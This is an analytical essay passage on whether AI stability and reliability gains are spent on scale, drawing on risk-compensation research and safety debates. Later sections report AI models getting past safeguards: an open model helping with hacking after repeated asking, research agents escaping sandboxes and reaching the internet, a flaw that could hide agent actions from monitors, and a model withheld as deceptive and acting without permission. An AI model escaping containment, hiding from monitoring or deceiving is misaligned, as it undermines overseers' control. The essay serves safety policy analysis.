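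Depth also has a practical drawback, because layers have to run one after another, while many chips can share the work of a wide layer or a large set of experts. So after 2015, residual connections were already good enough for the depth that language models later used. Growth in width and in the number of experts created different problems, which developers addressed with QK-norm, muP and changes to expert routing.

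### GPT-2 and ViT-22B

A bigger model can be more dangerous, but the evidence is uneven. GPT-2, a pre-norm model, is the earliest clear case of a developer treating a larger language model as a risk. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it released the model in stages during 2019: the smallest version in February, one with about 350 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

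The staged release shows that OpenAI's researchers expected a larger model to bring more risk. By November, after nine months, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But the delay may have helped prevent some, and misuse of generated text is hard to detect.

ViT-22B had fourteen times as many parameters as GPT-2, a size that QK-norm directly made possible. I know of no alarm about its release or abilities comparable to the alarm about GPT-2. The model turns an image into numbers that a classifier can use, and it was only slightly more accurate on ImageNet than its predecessor. Image recognition has harmful uses, such as surveillance, but such a small improvement hardly changes them. This comparison suggests that parameter count is not a good measure of risk.

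### Cyber tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro offers better evidence about risk. DeepSeek has published its stability methods, including mHC, and its weights are available to anyone. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of its hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first test used 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before V4-Pro. AISI gives the second result less weight because it used fewer simulated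 networks than individual tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when asked to take apart a compiled program, but it complied after being asked again a few times. Once a developer releases weights, it can't monitor how people use them, ban a user or withdraw the model. At advertised rates, a network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5.

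These results show that V4-Pro is a real source of risk, but not how much of that risk came from stable training. AISI did not test V4-Flash, the much smaller model in the same series. Testing both would give a much better idea of how much size contributed. V4-Pro's low price probably comes more from its sparse experts and compressed attention than from mHC. GLM-5.2, another open model, did better than V4-Pro in both of AISI's tests, so a model evidently doesn't need V4-Pro's particular stability methods to reach that level of skill.

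AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Kimi K3, the successor to Moonshot's K2. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

### Why closed models can't be judged this way

The models that worry AISI most are closed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The companies have not published the models' sizes, architectures or training logs, so outsiders cannot tell whether a jump came from a larger stable training run, better data, more practice with tools or a combination of these.

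The open models that AISI tested were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, so by studying public methods we learn mainly about models that are no longer the most capable. This leaves a gap in the evidence where the risk is greatest. Closed developers may use the same published techniques, but they may also have methods of their own. They can also monitor users and tighten safeguards after release, so a more capable closed model may be harder to misuse than a weaker open one.

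### Stability in reinforcement learning

Much of the recent growth in risky abilities probably comes from training done after the main training run. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon team used it to teach separate versions of its flagship model to search, use tools, do office work, reason about science and follow instructions, and then merged the versions. Attacking a computer network requires similar skills, because the model has to act, look at the result and change its plan over many steps.

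Moving from conventional to reasoning models can bring a large gain compared with any measured for normalization. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable without adding parameters or layers.

Reinforcement learning has its own stability problems. When the K2-Horizon team trained its 0.9-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the model suffered entropy collapse, in which it concentrated probability on too few answers and stopped producing alternatives. Alternating between mathematics and programming avoided this. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng et al., 2025), or GSPO, describes a more general fix that Alibaba's Qwen team developed for mixture-of-experts models.

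An earlier method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The answers come from a slightly older version of the model, so GRPO corrects for the difference by comparing each token's probability under the new and old versions. These ratios can be very noisy. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.03, its ratio is 3, and that token's contribution to the update can triple unless clipping limits it. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

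$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each version gives to the answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a ratio of 3 changes $s$ by only about 0.1%.

Mixture-of-experts models make the noise worse. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after each update, which could sharply alter a token's probability. The Qwen team had previously stabilized GRPO by storing and reusing the old choices of experts, much as DeepSeek later did with Anticipatory Routing during pretraining. GSPO made the stored choices unnecessary, which saved memory and communication.

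Zheng and colleagues report that their model kept improving as they used more training compute and longer answers, and they credit GSPO with some of the progress in the Qwen3 models. They therefore used the added stability to do more reinforcement learning, without adding parameters. They do not measure whether this made the models more dangerous. Replaying the old expert choices already worked as a substitute, so the Qwen team could have continued without GSPO by using more computing resources.

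## Whether reliability research in general is spent on larger systems

Some AI safety researchers think developers spend most reliability gains much as the Qwen team did, on more training or larger systems, even when the people doing the research want to make AI safer. Their argument has three steps:

1. A reliability gain creates slack, or spare margin.
2. Competition rewards developers who use the slack.
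3. Developers therefore turn the gain into larger or more widely used systems, until the margin is back where it started.

A simple model shows when the whole margin would disappear. Suppose a training run of size $s$ fails with probability $s/r$, where $r$ measures how reliable the developer's methods are. A successful run is worth $s$, and every run costs $ks^2$. The expected profit is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{s}{r}\right) - ks^2$$

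The most profitable size and the failure probability that comes with it are

$$s = \frac{1}{2(1/r + k)}, \qquad \frac{s}{r} = \frac{1}{2(1 + kr)}$$

If size costs nothing ($k = 0$), doubling $r$ doubles the best size, and half of all runs still fail. If $k = 1$, doubling $r$ from 1 to 2 makes the best size only a third larger, and the failure probability falls from 25% to 17%. In this model, a developer keeps part of the gain in reliability whenever something else, such as the price of chips, makes size expensive. The full claim therefore requires both that developers compete and that reliability is the main limit on size.

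### Cars and stretched systems

The best-known version of the argument is about cars. From the mid-1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman disagreed in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers trade safety against speed, so they drive faster when their cars protect them better. Economists call this risk compensation. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and the actual number was about the same. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died in cars but more pedestrians were killed.

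Later research mostly contradicts the claim that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit. Leon Robertson criticized Peltzman's statistical model in 1977, and his own comparison of older and newer cars, published in 1981, found that the rules had saved many lives. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt use across the United States. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive more carelessly.

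David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, makes a similar claim about organizations. His "law of stretched systems", which he credits to Larry Hirschhorn, holds that organizations run every system at its capacity and use any improvement to work faster or more intensively. In one of his examples, from the 1991 Gulf War, designers meant military equipment to lighten the operators' work, but commanders used it to demand more of them.

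AI companies have more in common with Woods's organizations than with Peltzman's drivers, because managers under competitive pressure decide how to use an improvement. But Woods's law generalizes from case studies that weren't a random sample, and it is hard to disprove if any increase in activity counts as support. Commercial aviation is a counterexample to the law's more pessimistic reading, because the industry used its improvements to grow and also became safer. Airlines carry far more passengers than they did in the 1970s, and the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen greatly.

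### Whether reliable products arrive sooner or safer

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, applied a similar argument to AI research. He scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He gave 8 out of 10 to interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, but only 1 to out-of-distribution robustness, which keeps a system working when conditions differ from those in training. He explained the low score partly by arguing that companies need robust systems before they can sell products, so they have a strong incentive to fund the research themselves.

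Critch was writing about robustness, which is a form of behavioural reliability rather than training stability, but the same economic question applies to both. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised it in the comments on Critch's post, asking whether Critch was assuming that companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. If they do, better research brings the release forward without making the released system any more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed.

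Suppose a system scores 40 for reliability and 40 for speed, and both scores rise by 5 points a year. A research result then adds 10 points of reliability. The table shows when the company releases the system under each rule, and its reliability at that point.

| Release rule | Without the result | With the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 50 | after 2 years, at 50 | immediately, at 50 |
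| Reliability and speed add up to 100 | after 2 years, at 50 | after 1 year, at 55 |

Both rules lead to an earlier release, but under Christiano's, users also keep half of the reliability gain. Critch replied that a fixed level was "more or less" his assumption, because he thinks reliability dominates real decisions about when to release a technology. Neither offered data on how companies decide. Critch thought robustness research did little directly for humanity's long-term survival, but he considered it worth learning about and didn't conclude that people should avoid it.

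Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, went further, arguing that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. People can ask an obedient model to help them build a dangerous one, for example by writing code for it. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models, which speeds up development. When researchers find new ways to make AI do what people want, companies use them "almost instantly" to ship products faster. Critch therefore wants technical researchers to work out who will use their ideas and for what. He bases these claims on about fifteen years of watching the field, not on a systematic study.

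Critch gave interpretability a high score in 2020 but listed it among his examples of misuse in 2024. The two positions are compatible because the 2020 score depended on interpretability's political effect. If researchers can already explain some of what a model does, companies can't easily tell a government that explanations are impossible. Interpretability can both make regulation easier and speed up a race between developers, and which effect is larger depends on the society where it is used.

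David Krueger describes a related problem in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, meaning one that doesn't do what its operators intend. But as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy, a stage Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". He imagines a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Many people would accept that risk to their own lives for so much money. But with about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, nearly all of them people other than the developer. A driver who speeds also increases the risk to himself. AI developers bear a much smaller share of the danger they create, so they have less reason to keep a safety margin.

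### Measuring safety separately from capability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that safety researchers should avoid "capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI systems more capable in general, and look for work that improves safety more than it improves everything else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, calls this differential safety progress and tests whether popular safety benchmarks can detect it.

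The study collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test's scores to the same mean and spread. It then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it served as its capabilities score. The study used the Spearman correlation to measure how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score agreed with their ranking by safety score. It also compared the safety ranking with a ranking by training computation, for models where that figure could be found or estimated.

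| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, MT-Bench, which grades conversations on how well they match human preferences, is as much a test of capability as they are. A company could train a larger model, get a higher alignment score and announce it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

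The correlations show that a bigger model usually does better on these benchmarks whatever its developer did about safety, so a rising score is poor evidence that a reliability gain was kept as a safety margin. They don't show that safety research causes companies to build larger models. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Their advice weakens the general claim, because if some safety properties improve without making a model more capable, a developer can't easily convert that improvement into scale, and researchers can choose to work on those properties.

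### Christiano on avoiding useful research

Critics have made this argument about Christiano's own research. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. The critics say RLHF made language models more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer.

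Christiano replied in 2023 that he thought RLHF had made little difference to companies' income so far, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

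He also opposed avoiding all work that makes AI more useful. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. If researchers hold back, people underestimate what AI can do, and progress may come later but more abruptly. Researchers would also lose experience, because trying the basic solutions first helps them test ideas about hard alignment problems. He thinks most of the effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous.

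One critic replied that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano instead credited ChatGPT's conversational design, its easy access and several years of progress that the public hadn't noticed. They disagree about what would have happened without RLHF, which is similar to asking whether a stability technique had an available substitute. Christiano and Critch may agree that alignment research usually speeds up AI development, but Christiano thinks the effect is small and worth accepting. He doesn't assume that RLHF research is always good, and he wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure.

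### What the stability techniques add

Several stability techniques fit the argument's middle step, that competition rewards using slack. Nvidia reordered LayerNorm to train a larger BERT, and Google used QK-norm to train ViT-22B. But developers used batch normalization mainly to finish training sooner, muP to reduce the compute needed for tuning, and mHC to keep using a design that had a lower loss.

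It is harder to show that the margin returns to its earlier level, because that would require failure rates for comparable runs before and after a technique spread, and companies rarely publish them. The available evidence is mixed. K2-Horizon's engineers accepted many spikes in return for a high learning rate, which looks like using up a margin. Moonshot's engineers seem to have kept some margin even at a very large size, since they reported no spikes in training Kimi K2. Developers also add QK-norm and z-loss to very small models as a precaution, so they are evidently willing to leave some margin unused when doing so has almost no downside.

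Nvidia and Google already wanted larger models when they ran into a failure and looked for a fix, so in their cases the demand for scale led to the stability research. This order of events also fits poorly with the argument, in which a gain comes first and a developer then decides how to use it.

### Was there a safety margin to spend?

One objection is that the people who developed these techniques wanted better performance, much as a builder might buy a stronger crane to lift heavier loads, so no one diverted a safety margin to another use. On this view, we can learn little from the history of normalization about research done for the sake of safety.

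Inventors don't control how others use a published technique, which partly answers the objection. Kaiming He's group designed residual connections for image recognition, and within two years DeepMind was using them to play Go. A company that adopts an alignment technique has the same commercial reasons to use it fully as a company that adopts LayerNorm. The comparison is therefore relevant, but the objection still weakens it. Companies may treat a safety technique differently if their customers, staff or regulators expect them to keep its safety benefit, and nobody has such expectations about LayerNorm.

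A second objection is that a failed pretraining run wastes money without protecting anyone. When an 8-billion-parameter vision model diverges, its developer loses computing time, but the public isn't harmed. More stable training therefore doesn't remove any protection.

Someone who accepts the general claim can point out that training instability used to limit the size of models, even if no one intended it to. But it was a bad limit, because it blocked harmless image classifiers as readily as it would have blocked dangerous systems, and engineers could remove it by putting a normalization layer in the right place.

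The objection also applies less well to reinforcement learning with agents. In ordinary pretraining, a model only predicts text while its weights change. An agent in reinforcement learning runs programs and may reach other computers, so it can do harm before training ends, even if its loss or reward looks stable. Whether to continue such a run has therefore become a question of safety as well as money.

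### Benefits to safety research

Stable training also helps people who study safety. If half of all runs diverge, a researcher who needs ten finished models has to start about twenty. Small differences between training methods are easier to see when the random seed matters less. Wortsman and colleagues used small models to study the training failures of large ones, and safety researchers with little money could investigate other kinds of failure the same way. Christiano's point about basic solutions also supports this, since nobody can study the behaviour of a model that didn't finish training.

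But capability researchers get the same help, and there are more of them. Suppose a technique doubles the pace of both kinds of research. If safety researchers needed ten years to solve a problem and dangerous systems were eight years away, they would now need five years and have four, so the dangerous systems would still come first. Legislators and courts, whose work stable training does not speed up, would have four years to prepare instead of eight. A technique helps safety researchers finish first only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research, which is Hendrycks's test, or if developers use some of the time it saves to study a model before they build the next one.

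### What would stop the spending

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

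The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet during these tests. OpenAI said it had not found a route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. During a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

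The pause partly fits the argument that reliability research is used to build larger systems, because better security allowed training to resume. But OpenAI also accepted a lasting restriction when it cut off internet access, and it gave up 11 days of work on its best models.

In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This looks like an example of Critch's fixed level of reliability, since OpenAI did not release a model that fell short of it. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it kept its investment in pretraining.

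On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed more generally that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training.

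The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures in OpenAI's proposed guidelines. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks. A live monitor should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines do not cover deploying a finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

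Aviation regulators have used a rule of this kind. Until 1985, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, regulators extended the limit to 120 minutes and later to 180 for aircraft and airlines that met strict standards. Airlines used the added reliability to fly longer and more direct routes, but an outside body decided how much of it they could use this way.

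A fixed standard still lets developers use up any gain beyond it. If developers must show in a safety case that the chance of a serious escape is below one in a thousand, a developer with better containment can train a more capable agent until the chance rises back to just under that limit. The standard stops the safety margin from shrinking further but doesn't widen it. If an escape by the new agent would do ten times as much harm, the limit has to fall to one in ten thousand to keep the expected harm the same.

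Anthropic's history shows how weak a voluntary rule can be. The company once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is the middle step of the spending argument.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model anyway, moving it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei called the delay substantial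 because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and one day's trading can't show that caution is good for business, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work achieves what used to take twelve, so a delay now loses more progress, but the company can also make it up sooner.

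Anthropic and OpenAI both want rules that bind their competitors. Amodei asked Congress to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety improves to match. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders said they had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Shared standards would spare careful companies that disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to Zvi.

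Such rules need a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity along with other tests. A limit on perplexity would directly restrict the use of stability techniques to train larger models, because this usually lowers perplexity. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could put its next reliability gain into reinforcement learning, as the Qwen team did, and stay under the limit. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.
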